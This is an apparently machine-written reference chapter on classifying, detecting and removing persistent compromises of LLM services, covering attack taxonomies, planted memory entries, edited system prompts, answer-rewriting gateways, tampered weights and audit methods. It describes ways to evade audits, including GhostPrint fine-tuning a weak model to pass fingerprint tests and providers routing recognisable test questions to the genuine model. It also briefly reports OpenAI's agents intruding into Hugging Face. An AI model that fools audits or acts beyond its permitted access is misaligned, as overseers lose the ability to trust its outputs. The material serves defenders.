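A false summary looks the same to its reader whether it comes from a planted memory entry, an edited system prompt or a gateway that rewrites text. The people who repair the system have to tell these apart, because deleting a memory entry doesn't fix a compromised gateway. Taxonomies, which sort attacks by stated properties, are meant to help. The best-known ones cover planted memories and altered weights fairly well but are weaker on gateways, and none has a standard place to record whose answers changed.

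### What a taxonomy has to do

A taxonomy should have a category for every incident. Otherwise, analysts will either omit incidents that do not fit or force them into the nearest category, and both distort the counts.

A security taxonomy should put attacks that need different defences in different categories. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that many surveys would use the label "adversarial inputs" both for a mathematically optimised change to a model's input and for a planted document that corrupts an agent's memory. A designer can't tell from that label where to put the defence, which belongs in the model for the optimised input and in the software that manages memory for the planted document.

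Two people who classify the same case should also reach the same result. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 80% of cases. With two equally common categories, chance would produce 50% agreement, so κ is 0.6. With ten equally common categories, chance would produce 10% agreement, so κ is about 0.78. There is little evidence of how consistently people classify AI attacks. Chu sorted 116 papers alone and did not formally test whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

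### What four schemes sort by

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions. MITRE sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step. It calls these aims tactics and lists 16, from reconnaissance to impact. Each tactic includes techniques, the methods an attacker might use, so one incident normally receives several labels. MITRE also marks each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps readers distinguish attacks that criminals have used from those that only researchers have shown. The catalogue changes quickly. Version 2026.07 added a technique for altering the templates and built-in instructions packaged with a model file.

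NIST's 2025 taxonomy (AI 100-2) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by when they occur in the model's life cycle. For generative AI, the attacker's goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of ten major risks for LLM applications. The list is more a set of priorities than a full classification, and it mixes different kinds of entries. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection is a method, the supply chain is a weak point, and misinformation is a consequence. One attack can easily involve all three. OWASP has a separate list for agents.

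The newest of the four, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), comes from the networking and security company Cisco and sorts attacks by objective. Its 19 objectives contain 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. A further level covers the exact tools and steps used, but it has no fixed list because these change too fast. Each technique is placed under one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many serve several. Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are types of harmful content, such as hate speech. Only two come under persistence: injecting text into memory and tampering with an agent's profile.

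### Six cases under the four schemes

Six cases show how the schemes work in practice:

- the memory entry that put Harbor Clearing into expense summaries;
- the edit to Grok's system prompt;
- a gateway that turns "missed the target" into "met the target";
- weights altered in the memory of a running model;
- the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents;
- the PoeLLM cryptocurrency miner, which left answers intact as far as anyone has reported.

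The placements in the table are based on an interpretation of each scheme's definitions. "Goal only" means the scheme describes what the attacker wants but has no category for the method.

| Case | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP list for LLM applications | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted memory entry | Several: Memory; LLM Prompt Injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Several: memory injection; indirect prompt injection; memory system corruption |
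| Altered system prompt | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Goal only: integrity violation | None | Agent profile tampering |
| Rewriting gateway | None specific | Goal only: integrity violation | Supply chain, loosely | Communication compromise, but no matching technique |
| Weights changed in memory | Poison AI Model | Model poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Weight poisoning, as a supply chain threat |
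| Agent-run intrusion | Several: Generate Malicious Commands; Deploy AI Agent, loosely | None | None for the victim | Several, all partial: unauthorised access; malicious workflows |
| Miner that leaves answers intact | None | None, unless it slows the service | None | Cost harvesting or repurposing, loosely |

Every scheme has a category that fits a planted memory entry, and two schemes have several. Microsoft classified the hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons under two ATLAS techniques, AI Agent Context Poisoning and LLM Prompt Injection. The two labels are compatible because prompt injection describes how the text gets the model to obey, while context poisoning describes how the effect lasts. But anyone who counts incidents by technique will count this one twice. Microsoft also used the general code for context poisoning instead of the narrower one for memory, so another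 analyst could reasonably have classified the attack differently.

ATLAS has a technique that could cover the altered Grok system prompt, since its definition mentions system prompts. However, MITRE lists it only for agentic AI, and it is debatable whether a bot that replies to posts is an agent. The technique added in July 2026 better suits the requests that tried to build "begware" models on Ollama decoys, because those instructions would have been stored with the model. MITRE rates both techniques as demonstrated rather than realized, even though xAI reported the Grok edit in May 2025. OWASP's entry on system prompts concerns leaks rather than alterations.

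The gateway is the hardest of the output-changing cases to classify. MITRE has an entry for services that resell access to AI models, but it treats them as infrastructure that attackers use, for example to hide who is sending requests. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the reseller attacked its own customers. ATLAS also covers compromised AI software, which fits the malware in LiteLLM's updates but not a dishonest owner who runs unmodified software and adds a rewriting step. Chang and colleagues come closest, since their objective of communication compromise includes altering messages between an AI system and its users. But the techniques they list under it concern rogue agents, the boundaries between sessions, and flaws in the protocols that connect tools, and none is simply changing an answer on its way to the user.

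Every scheme has a category for altered weights, although the definitions mostly describe poisoning before a model is deployed. ATLAS classifies such changes under persistence, which is accurate for a tampered file but misleading for a flipped bit in GPU memory, because the flip disappears when the server loads clean weights. ATLAS gives the same label to a malicious entry planted in an LLM's saved memory, which can remain after the server is gone.

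The two intrusions fit least well. The ATLAS technique Deploy AI Agent describes an attacker who launches an agent inside the victim's environment and sets its goals. OpenAI's agents started outside Hugging Face, and nobody had chosen it as a target. OWASP's "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system has too much freedom to act, describes OpenAI's problem better than Hugging Face's. In ATLAS, MITRE mentions resource hijacking, the category that fits the miner, only to contrast it with cost harvesting, in which the attacker wants to run up the victim's bill. The omission is reasonable because ATT&CK already covers resource hijacking, and a miner behaves much the same on an AI server as it does anywhere else.

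A more serious omission is that no technique under MITRE ATLAS's impact tactic is dedicated to giving users selectively false answers. The techniques there include overloading a service, eroding confidence in a model and causing financial or social harm. MITRE notes in defining the tactic that business processes can look fine while serving an attacker's goals, and manipulated output appears as a possible result in some definitions elsewhere in ATLAS. To find every incident in which users received altered answers, a researcher would therefore have to read the cases one by one.

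### Does Cisco's criticism of the other schemes hold?

Chang and colleagues argue that each earlier framework covers only part of the problem. Their supporting table rates five approaches on seven dimensions, and Cisco's own framework gets "yes" on all seven. Cisco has an obvious interest in that result. Most of the dimensions, such as content safety and coverage of the whole life cycle and several kinds of media, are also design goals that Chang and colleagues set for their framework, so it was almost certain to score well.

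Some of Chang and colleagues' criticisms are fair. ATLAS doesn't classify harmful content in any detail, a list of ten risks is bound to leave things out, and NIST states that its own terms are not exhaustive. The weak treatment of rewriting gateways also supports the general claim that the taxonomies have gaps, although Chang and colleagues do not use that example.

Other criticisms were out of date or too strong when the framework appeared in December 2025. The table marks ATLAS "no" for agents and tools, although on 30 September MITRE had added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and misusing its tools. "Partial" would have been fairer, since ATLAS had little on groups of agents attacking one another. The claim that ATLAS does not prescribe controls is also hard to reconcile with its list of defensive measures, the oldest of which date from April 2023.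 One, published in October 2025, covers protecting agents' memory.

Chang and colleagues also object that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. Whether this is a weakness depends on the reader's purpose. A team planning tests for a new product wants to know what could happen, but someone studying past attacks is better served by a catalogue that separates documented attacks from possible ones. The maturity labels in ATLAS help readers make that distinction.

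The six cases expose gaps in Cisco's scheme too. It has no good category for the agent-run intrusion, and its only subtechnique for repurposed computing concerns inflated costs. It also puts false answers caused by attacks under the same heading as ordinary factual errors, "Hallucinations / Misinformation". More fundamentally, Cisco's report uses some codes inconsistently, so two careful analysts could give an incident the same code and mean different things by it. OB-005 stands for "system manipulation" in the main text and "persistence" in the appendix, and AITech-1.3 is "multi-agent prompt injection" in one place and "goal manipulation" in the other.

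### Three schemes from researchers

Academic schemes use other criteria. Brodt and colleagues' promptware kill chain sorts attacks by stage, which shows how far an attack got. It covers only attacks that work through a malicious prompt, so of the six cases, only the planted memory entry clearly belongs in it. A gateway that edits an answer after the model has written it, for example, uses no such prompt.

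The review *LLM in the Middle*, by Moia and colleagues, is broader, covering 198 studies of attacks and defences selected from 2,217 search results. It labels each threat by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, rates its severity, and matches it to kinds of system, such as chatbots, agents and applications that retrieve documents. Matching threats to systems is valuable because the same threat can be serious in one system and irrelevant in another. A poisoned document store, for instance, cannot affect an application that never retrieves documents. But the three labels are too broad to guide a repair, because attacks that alter a memory entry, the system prompt, the gateway or the model's weights all damage integrity, and each needs a different remedy.

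Chu comes closest to the questions that matter for a persistent compromise. The survey sorts attacks on AI agents along two axes. One is the part of the system under attack, divided into seven layers: foundation model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem, and governance. The other is time:

| Class | When the attack takes effect |
|---|---|
| T1, instantaneous | Within one call to the model |
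| T2, session-persistent | Within one session |
| T3, cross-session cumulative | Across sessions, through something written to memory |
| T4, sub-session-stack | Through model weights or training data, or with no distinct malicious content at all |

The grid has 7 × 4 = 28 cells. Chu made 144 assignments of the 116 papers to these cells, since some papers belonged in more than one. The six cells that combine the top three layers with T3 or T4 make up 21% of the grid but hold only 9 of the assignments (6.3%). Chu concludes that researchers have neglected slow attacks on groups of agents, supply chains and governance.

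One of the coding rules exaggerates this result, because Chu assigned ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster class, which moved them out of the nearly empty cells. The neglect is probably still real, because the share stayed below 9% when Chu varied the coding. Chu also found no benchmark that tested T3 or T4 threats in the literature up to April 2026, but multi-session tests by Yang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues now measure T3 threats to memory.

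The time classes are less useful for judging how long a compromise lasts. A planted memory entry is clearly T3. An altered system prompt affects every session, but it has no class under Chu's coding rules because it is neither written to memory nor part of the weights. A gateway changes each answer within a single call, which suggests T1, but its owner may keep doing so for months. Weights altered in GPU memory count as T4 because of where the change is, but the change may be gone after the next restart. T3 and T4 depend on where the malicious content is as well as how long it lasts, so a higher class number does not necessarily mean a longer compromise.

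### A classification by five questions

The classification below is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it. It starts with the affected component, an idea taken from Chu, and reuses the types of text change described in the earlier comparison of altered summaries. An analyst answers five questions instead of looking for one category.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What part of the platform is altered? | Stored text; standing instructions; weights; serving software or machines; gateway; nothing that shapes answers |
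| How long does the change survive? | Until after the next request, a new session, a restart, a rebuild or new hardware |
| Whose answers are affected? | One user's; a group's; every user's; nobody's |
| How do the answers change? | Omission; softening; substitution; shifted emphasis; added material; general damage; no change |
| What directs the attack once it is in place? | Nothing; an ordinary program; an AI model; a person |

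Any of these questions can be answered "unknown". That answer must be kept separate from "nobody's" and "no change", because a lack of reports may mean only that nobody checked.

The questions expand on the three conditions for a persistent compromise. The question about the altered part identifies what the attacker controls, the one about survival measures persistence, and the next two describe the effect. The last question adds to the three conditions and matters for clean-up, because a planted sentence stays deleted, but a person or a model may detect the deletion and try again.

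Classifying an attack first by the part it alters helps show which controls could detect it. Chu offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another, which explains why scanning the weights will never find a false entry in memory. The result has limits because real attacks often cross layers.

| Case | Part altered | Survives | Whose answers | Change | Directed by |
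|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted memory entry | Stored text | New hardware, if the operator keeps the database | One user's | Substitution of a payee | Nothing |
| Altered system prompt (Grok) | Standing instructions | At least a new session; the rest is unknown | Every user of the bot | Added political claims | Nothing after the edit |
| Rewriting gateway | Gateway | New hardware at the provider | Customers of the gateway | Substitution | A program or an AI model |
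| Weights changed in memory | Weights | New sessions, but not the loading of clean weights | Every user of that copy | Substitution in the cases shown; other answers unknown | Nothing |
| Agent-run intrusion (Hugging Face) | Machines, with no known change to what users received | New sessions, but not a rebuild | Nobody's, as far as is known | None found | AI models |
| Miner (PoeLLM) | Machines, but nothing known to shape answers | Unknown | Unknown; none reported | Unknown; none reported | An ordinary program and a person |

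The four cases that change answers now have different descriptions, and the first two columns help identify the repair for each. An operator can delete the memory entry, restore the system prompt or reload the weights, but customers of the gateway have to stop using it.

The two intrusions look similar in the earlier columns but differ in the later ones, which list "none found" for Hugging Face, where the company checked, and "unknown" for PoeLLM, where there is no sign that anyone did. An ordinary taxonomy would lose this difference by recording both as intrusions without an effect on output.

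Attacks that work only in combination are hard to classify. For example, Shao and colleagues' CORDYCEPS backdoor makes a model follow instructions hidden in harmless-looking statements. If an attacker plants such a statement in the document store of a backdoored model, the analyst would have to record two altered parts, the weights and the stored text, with different lifetimes. Removing either part stops that attack, so the compromise lasts only until the first one is removed. But if only the statement is removed, the attacker can plant another and change the answers in a new way.

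Classifying the parts separately is no better, because neither part changes any answers on its own, so each would be classified as "no change". The five questions cover one alteration at a time and cannot record that one depends on another. A sequence of ATLAS techniques or the stages of a kill chain can show that dependence more clearly.

### Is another taxonomy worth having?

There is a good case against adding another classification, because analysts can combine the existing ones. Many ATLAS entries give the number of the matching ATT&CK entry, so analysts can use ATT&CK to label a cryptocurrency miner on an LLM server and ATLAS to label a poisoned memory. Chu has published a mapping from OWASP's list and ATLAS to the seven layers. A new scheme would require more training and more translation between vocabularies, and it would leave more incidents that nobody can compare with older ones.

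Combining schemes also has drawbacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release of ATT&CK has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, a total of 706 entries before ATLAS is added. The links between catalogues are also incomplete. MITRE's *Memory*, a page in the organisation's catalogue of defences, repeats the ATLAS definition of memory poisoning but does not yet link it to any of the digital objects that the catalogue uses to match attacks with defences. Neither ATLAS nor ATT&CK has a field for recording whose answers changed, so combining them does not provide one.

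The objection that more categories reduce agreement applies to the five questions with some force. Their listed answers allow

6 × 5 × 4 × 7 × 4 = 3,360

different descriptions, even before anyone writes "unknown", although many of these could never occur. Suppose two analysts give the same answer to any one question 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent. They will agree on all five in only

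0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of cases. A single list of ten categories might well do better.

That figure overstates the damage, because two analysts who differ on one question still agree on the other four. They can also see where they differ, whereas two analysts who chose different categories from a list may not know why they disagree. Some of the questions should be easy to answer consistently, such as whether a change survives a restart, which someone can test. Analysts will probably agree less often on whether a sentence has been softened or has only shifted its emphasis, because that requires judgement.

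The objection is therefore stronger against another full catalogue than against a few extra facts about each incident. ATLAS already describes how attackers get in and what they do next, but it has no fields for the event that finally removes the change, the group whose answers changed, or how those answers changed. Adding these three fields to an ATLAS record would capture most of what the five questions offer. Again assuming 90% agreement on each field, two analysts would match on all three in about 73% of cases.

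Chang and colleagues propose adding AI-specific fields to STIX, a standard format that organisations already use to exchange information about attacks. Adding three more would be a modest extension, but filling them in would be harder. Two of the three require investigators to know what users received during the compromise, so they will stay "unknown" wherever the operator kept no trustworthy record of the answers it delivered.

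## How a persistent compromise is detected and removed

An operator who suspects tampering needs to check both whether the platform is in its intended state and whether its answers are the ones that state would produce. Checking the state can find an altered file before anyone is misled, but it covers only the parts examined. Tampering anywhere between request and reply can be found by checking the answers, although this works only for the questions tested.

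### Checking the state

The simplest state check compares hashes. The operator records hashes of the weights file, the system prompt and the serving code when it approves them, then recomputes the hashes later to check whether they have changed. This check does not cover the copy of the weights in a running server's memory.

A hash is also only as trustworthy as the machine that computes it, since an intruder who controls a server can make it report the expected value. Measured startup is a way round this. Starting from code fixed in hardware, each component hashes the next one before running it, and a protected chip adds the result to a running record:

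mₖ = H(mₖ₋₁, H(cₖ))

Here *c*ₖ is the *k*-th component to start and *m*ₖ is the record after it. A tampered component cannot erase its own entry, because the previous component measured it and every later value depends on that measurement. In attestation, the machine then sends the signed record to a remote computer that has the correct value.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), calls for both techniques on AI chips. It also calls for the chips to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even when an attacker fully controls the host. Firmware carries out all the other protections, so an attacker who can change it can disable attestation too.

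Measured startup records only what a machine loaded as it started, so the GPUBreach attack, which disabled an instruction in the memory of a running GPU, would leave the record unchanged. The correct value that the record is compared with also has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a genuine signature, so a check against the company's published version would have passed.

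Saved memories and documents change every day, so they have no single correct hash. The operator can instead log every write with its cause, such as a user's request or a web page the assistant read, and look for entries that nobody can explain.

Two further checks test the service's answers. In the first, the operator sends the same request to two copies of the service built from separately stored files. If an attacker has altered only one copy, the answers should differ on the affected topics. In the second, a tester asks for a summary of a document and compares it with an existing list of the document's main facts, which can reveal omissions.

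| Check | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Weights, system prompt and code on disk | Changes in working memory; files that were bad when approved |
| Measured startup and attestation | Firmware and software that carry out *T*, *F* and *G*; the weights, if the measurement includes them | Changes after startup; stored text |
| Comparison of independent copies | Every part that the copies do not share | A planted document in a store that both copies search |
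| Tests with known answers | The whole path of the test request, including any gateway | Topics and users that the tests leave out |

Signed responses and attested gateways protect the stretch of *G* between the provider and the user.

### How many answers to check

Suppose an attacker alters a share *p* of all answers at random, and a tester examines *n* answers with a perfect check, one that recognises every altered answer and never flags a sound one. The probability of finding at least one altered answer is

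1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, then 300 checks give

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

As a rule of thumb, if an attacker alters a fraction *p* of answers, a tester needs to check about 3/*p* answers to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the attacker alters one answer in a thousand, the tester needs to check about 3,000.

In practice, reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer notices only half of the altered answers, the chance of catching at least one in 300 checks drops to about 78%. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of sound answers, there will be about three false alarms, twice the one or two altered answers likely to be caught. Someone then has to investigate each flag, usually by reading the source document.

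The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the answers that might be altered. An attacker who changes only what the model writes about one company leaves *p* at zero for a test set that never mentions it, and

1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

for every *n*. A million perfect checks would find nothing. A poisoned memory entry can escape in the same way, because a test account has its own memory and never loads the victim's.

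Sampling real traffic avoids this problem because the affected topic appears in the sample as often as users ask about it. But real requests have no known correct answers, so each response takes far more work to check. It takes less work to write tests for the topics an attacker would profit from, such as payment details, security incidents and the names of competitors. If the attacker alters every answer about a company, one good question about that company is more useful for detecting the change than thousands about other topics.

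### Comparing answers that vary anyway

Because models draw tokens at random, two uncompromised copies of a model rarely give identical answers, and turning off the randomness doesn't guarantee a match. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to two small models, using both commercial services and their own copies, with the models set to always choose the most probable token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of the copies.

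Differences between the answers of two copies of the same model have been attributed to the way GPUs calculate and to differences between providers' software. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. A mismatch between two copies is therefore normal, so a tester has to compare the distributions of many answers.

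One such test, called maximum mean discrepancy, uses a measure of similarity *k*, here the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. With *P* as the distribution of the service's answers and *Q* as that of a trusted copy, the test statistic is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where *x* and *x′* are answers from *P*, *y* and *y′* are answers from *Q*, and E is the average over many draws. If the two distributions are the same, answers resemble each other as much between the groups as within them and the result is zero. Samples never give exactly zero, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and sees how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

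### Audits for substituted models

Cai and colleagues applied this test and several others to a related problem, the secret substitution of a cheaper model. In much of their work, the substitute was a quantized copy of the original model, with its weights stored less precisely.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise a model's style | About 50% accuracy at telling a quantized copy from the original, the same as guessing |
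| Asking the model what it is | Usually reveals the model's family but not its size or precision; a system prompt can make it lie |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | With 20% of answers from a quantized copy of a large model, detects the substitution about as often as it raises a false alarm |
| Standard benchmarks | Nearly equal scores, such as 78.2% and 77.8% on one test of general knowledge |
| Comparing the probabilities of individual tokens | The strongest software method, but it needs a reference copy and a provider that discloses the probabilities |

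The classifier fails specifically on close copies. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, the same kind of classifier told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. A model with altered answers on one topic would probably be even harder to detect than a quantized copy, because it could behave exactly like the original on every other topic.

A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. An attacker inside the platform could do the same, so tests need to look like ordinary requests. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably exposes a determined provider, and favour running the model in attested hardware. In their trial with a small model, the hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, but by 15% when it handled one at a time.

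This pessimism applies mainly to customers. An operator that suspects an intruder on its own servers has the original weights, can read every token's probability and knows the settings, so it can use the strongest method in the table. The remaining obstacle is choosing which questions to ask the model.

A later audit, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), builds reference fingerprints for 16 models and tries to estimate what share of requests a gateway diverts to another model. It counts a flag as a false alarm only if the gateway was running the claimed model in the reference configuration. An honest gateway with different settings could therefore fail the audit, so a failure warrants investigation but does not prove fraud.

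Results can also change between tests. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of gateway and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven of them gained or lost a flag. Some services may have changed in the meantime, but a single clean result is still weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### How a weaker model can pass the audit

Fingerprint audits assume that nobody has trained a model to pass them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes GhostPrint, an attack that violates this assumption. A provider builds an imitation of the audit and uses it to find questions on which a weak model can already pass for a stronger one. The provider then fine-tunes the weak model on such questions and on the stronger model's answers, changing only a small set of added weights. The tuned model consistently passed representative fingerprint tests and remained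 usable for ordinary work.

Their mathematics explains why this is possible. Take one weight matrix from each model, and let *R* be the difference between them. The test questions, once the model has turned them into numbers, vary along *d* independent directions by amounts λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. Cheap fine-tuning can correct the weak model along *r* of those directions. The smallest average squared error it can achieve on the test questions is then at most

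‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + … + λ_d)

where ‖*R*‖ measures the size of the difference. If the questions are all much alike, as in an audit that keeps asking a model who made it, the first *r* directions contain nearly all the variation and the sum in brackets is close to zero. Varied questions make it larger. Zhang and colleagues also prove that this kind of fine-tuning cannot make the weaker matrix match the stronger one on every possible input, so an auditor with unlimited questions would win. The proofs concern a single matrix rather than a whole model.

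For the attack to work, the provider needs to know how the audit works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that a public audit has to disclose its methods to be credible. An operator testing its own service does not have to disclose its methods and can keep its questions secret, as long as the intruder cannot read them in the server's logs.

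In another respect, tampering is easier to hide than substitution. GhostPrint has to make a weak model resemble a strong one, whereas an intruder who alters a genuine model starts with the right behaviour and changes only a little of it. The proof that a weak model can't fully imitate a strong one therefore doesn't apply to tampering.

### The order of recovery

Once a check finds tampering, the operator has to remove it without destroying the evidence or letting the attacker back in. The order of the steps matters because several of them can undo or spoil one another.

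1. *Preserve evidence.* Copy the server's working memory, logs, settings, stored text and delivered answers. This comes first because a restart erases any tampering that exists only in working memory.
2. *Isolate the affected systems.* Move users to a clean service or stop serving them, and cut the machines' network connections without switching them off. Until then, the attacker can go on changing answers and watch what the defenders do.
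3. *Replace credentials*, working from an unaffected machine. Before isolation, the intruder might capture the new passwords and keys. After the rebuild would be too late, because a stolen login could open the new server or alter the copies used to build it.
4. *Rebuild from trusted copies* that predate the intrusion and match hashes kept elsewhere, and close the flaw that let the attacker in. The new server needs the new credentials from the start.
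5. *Inspect memory and stored documents.* Rebuilding leaves the databases as they were. The inspection has to wait for clean software, since a compromised server could hide planted entries or add more.
6. *Check firmware* before the old machines return to service, because an implant there could repeat the tampering on a rebuilt server.
7. *Find and correct decisions based on altered answers.* This requires knowing which answers changed and having a sound system with which to produce the right ones.

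The first steps can be reordered. If an assistant is giving dangerous medical advice, the operator should move users elsewhere immediately and copy the evidence from the isolated machine afterwards. Placing the firmware check sixth is also debatable. It comes late because it is slow and often needs the manufacturer's help, but an operator with a specific reason to suspect an implant should check the firmware before rebuilding, or rebuild on different hardware. Thiergart and colleagues point out that every other protection depends on firmware, which supports checking it earlier.

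The first step depends on having kept the right logs. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove how someone manipulated a system. Ordinary security logs may contain nothing unusual because, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out, an attack that works through text can look like any other successful request at the network level. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Defending AI Systems* that operators also record changes to an assistant's memory. The fifth step requires that record.

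Published guidance covers some of the later steps. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes sample procedures for injected memories, poisoned document stores and poisoned training data. Specialists still see a gap in incident-response procedures. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, whose scores put these procedures third among the most cost-effective areas for further work. Hugging Face's clean-up in July 2026 did not need the last step, because the company had found no altered models or datasets.

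Reviewing the answers given during the compromise can be the largest step. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers a day, 100 of them about a company that interests the attacker. If the tampering lasted 30 days, the operator has to review about 3,000 answers, or 3 million if it knows the period but not the topic. Software can rerun the stored requests on the clean platform and pick out answers whose facts or recommendations differ, for people to judge. The rerun has to use the documents and memory as they stood at the time, without the planted entries, or legitimate updates will show up as tampering.

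Correcting the altered answers does not undo what people or programs have already done with them. In the example of the softened payroll report, a second program had already left the incident out of the directors' weekly summary, and repairing the first summary would not put it back. The operator needs to find out who read each altered answer and which programs used it, starting with answers that affected payments, medical advice and security decisions. The operator should warn users as soon as it knows roughly when the tampering happened, well before it finishes this review, because they may be able to stop a payment or reopen a decision themselves.

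### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines a widely used scale of five security levels for how hard it is to break into an AI company. The scale draws on interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of added measures |
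|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access control and basic logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres; encryption keys in a central system |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; frequent comparison with a trusted configuration |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Protected hardware for weights in use; hardware limits on outgoing data |
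| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND considered level 5 unattainable at the time. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The scale covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity is important but left it outside the report's scope. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research methods and know-how, but it too is concerned with disclosure. The draft standard for level 5 by Thiergart and colleagues, however, aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

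### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

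Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the level required. A spokesperson said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, ynet reports. OpenAI said it protected its models with several layers of security, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

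Much of the coverage focused on Chinese state hackers, whom RAND's levels 4 and 5 address. But a company just below level 3 also falls short of RAND's benchmark for defending against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. An insider probably made the edit to Grok's system prompt, so weakness at this level matters for output integrity too.

The assessments describe how well the two companies could resist an attack. They are not evidence that anyone has altered either company's models, and ynet notes that the newspaper's report contains no evidence of theft either. SecurityWeek observes that theft and tampering can occur separately.

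The rating also doesn't measure resistance to tampering, because some of RAND's measures help against both theft and tampering and others help against only one. Comparing servers with a trusted configuration, a level 3 measure, could expose an edited system prompt as well as a tool for stealing weights. Limits on outgoing data make theft harder because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, but they would do little against an intruder who sends in one new sentence for the system prompt. A company could therefore raise its rating by making its weights harder to steal without making its model's answers much harder to change.

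Even the strictest design leaves part of this problem unsolved. The isolated network in Thiergart and colleagues' draft is for developing, training and using models inside the company. A public chatbot cannot run there because it has to accept requests from the internet. The gateways and customers' document stores that help determine what its users read cannot run there either.
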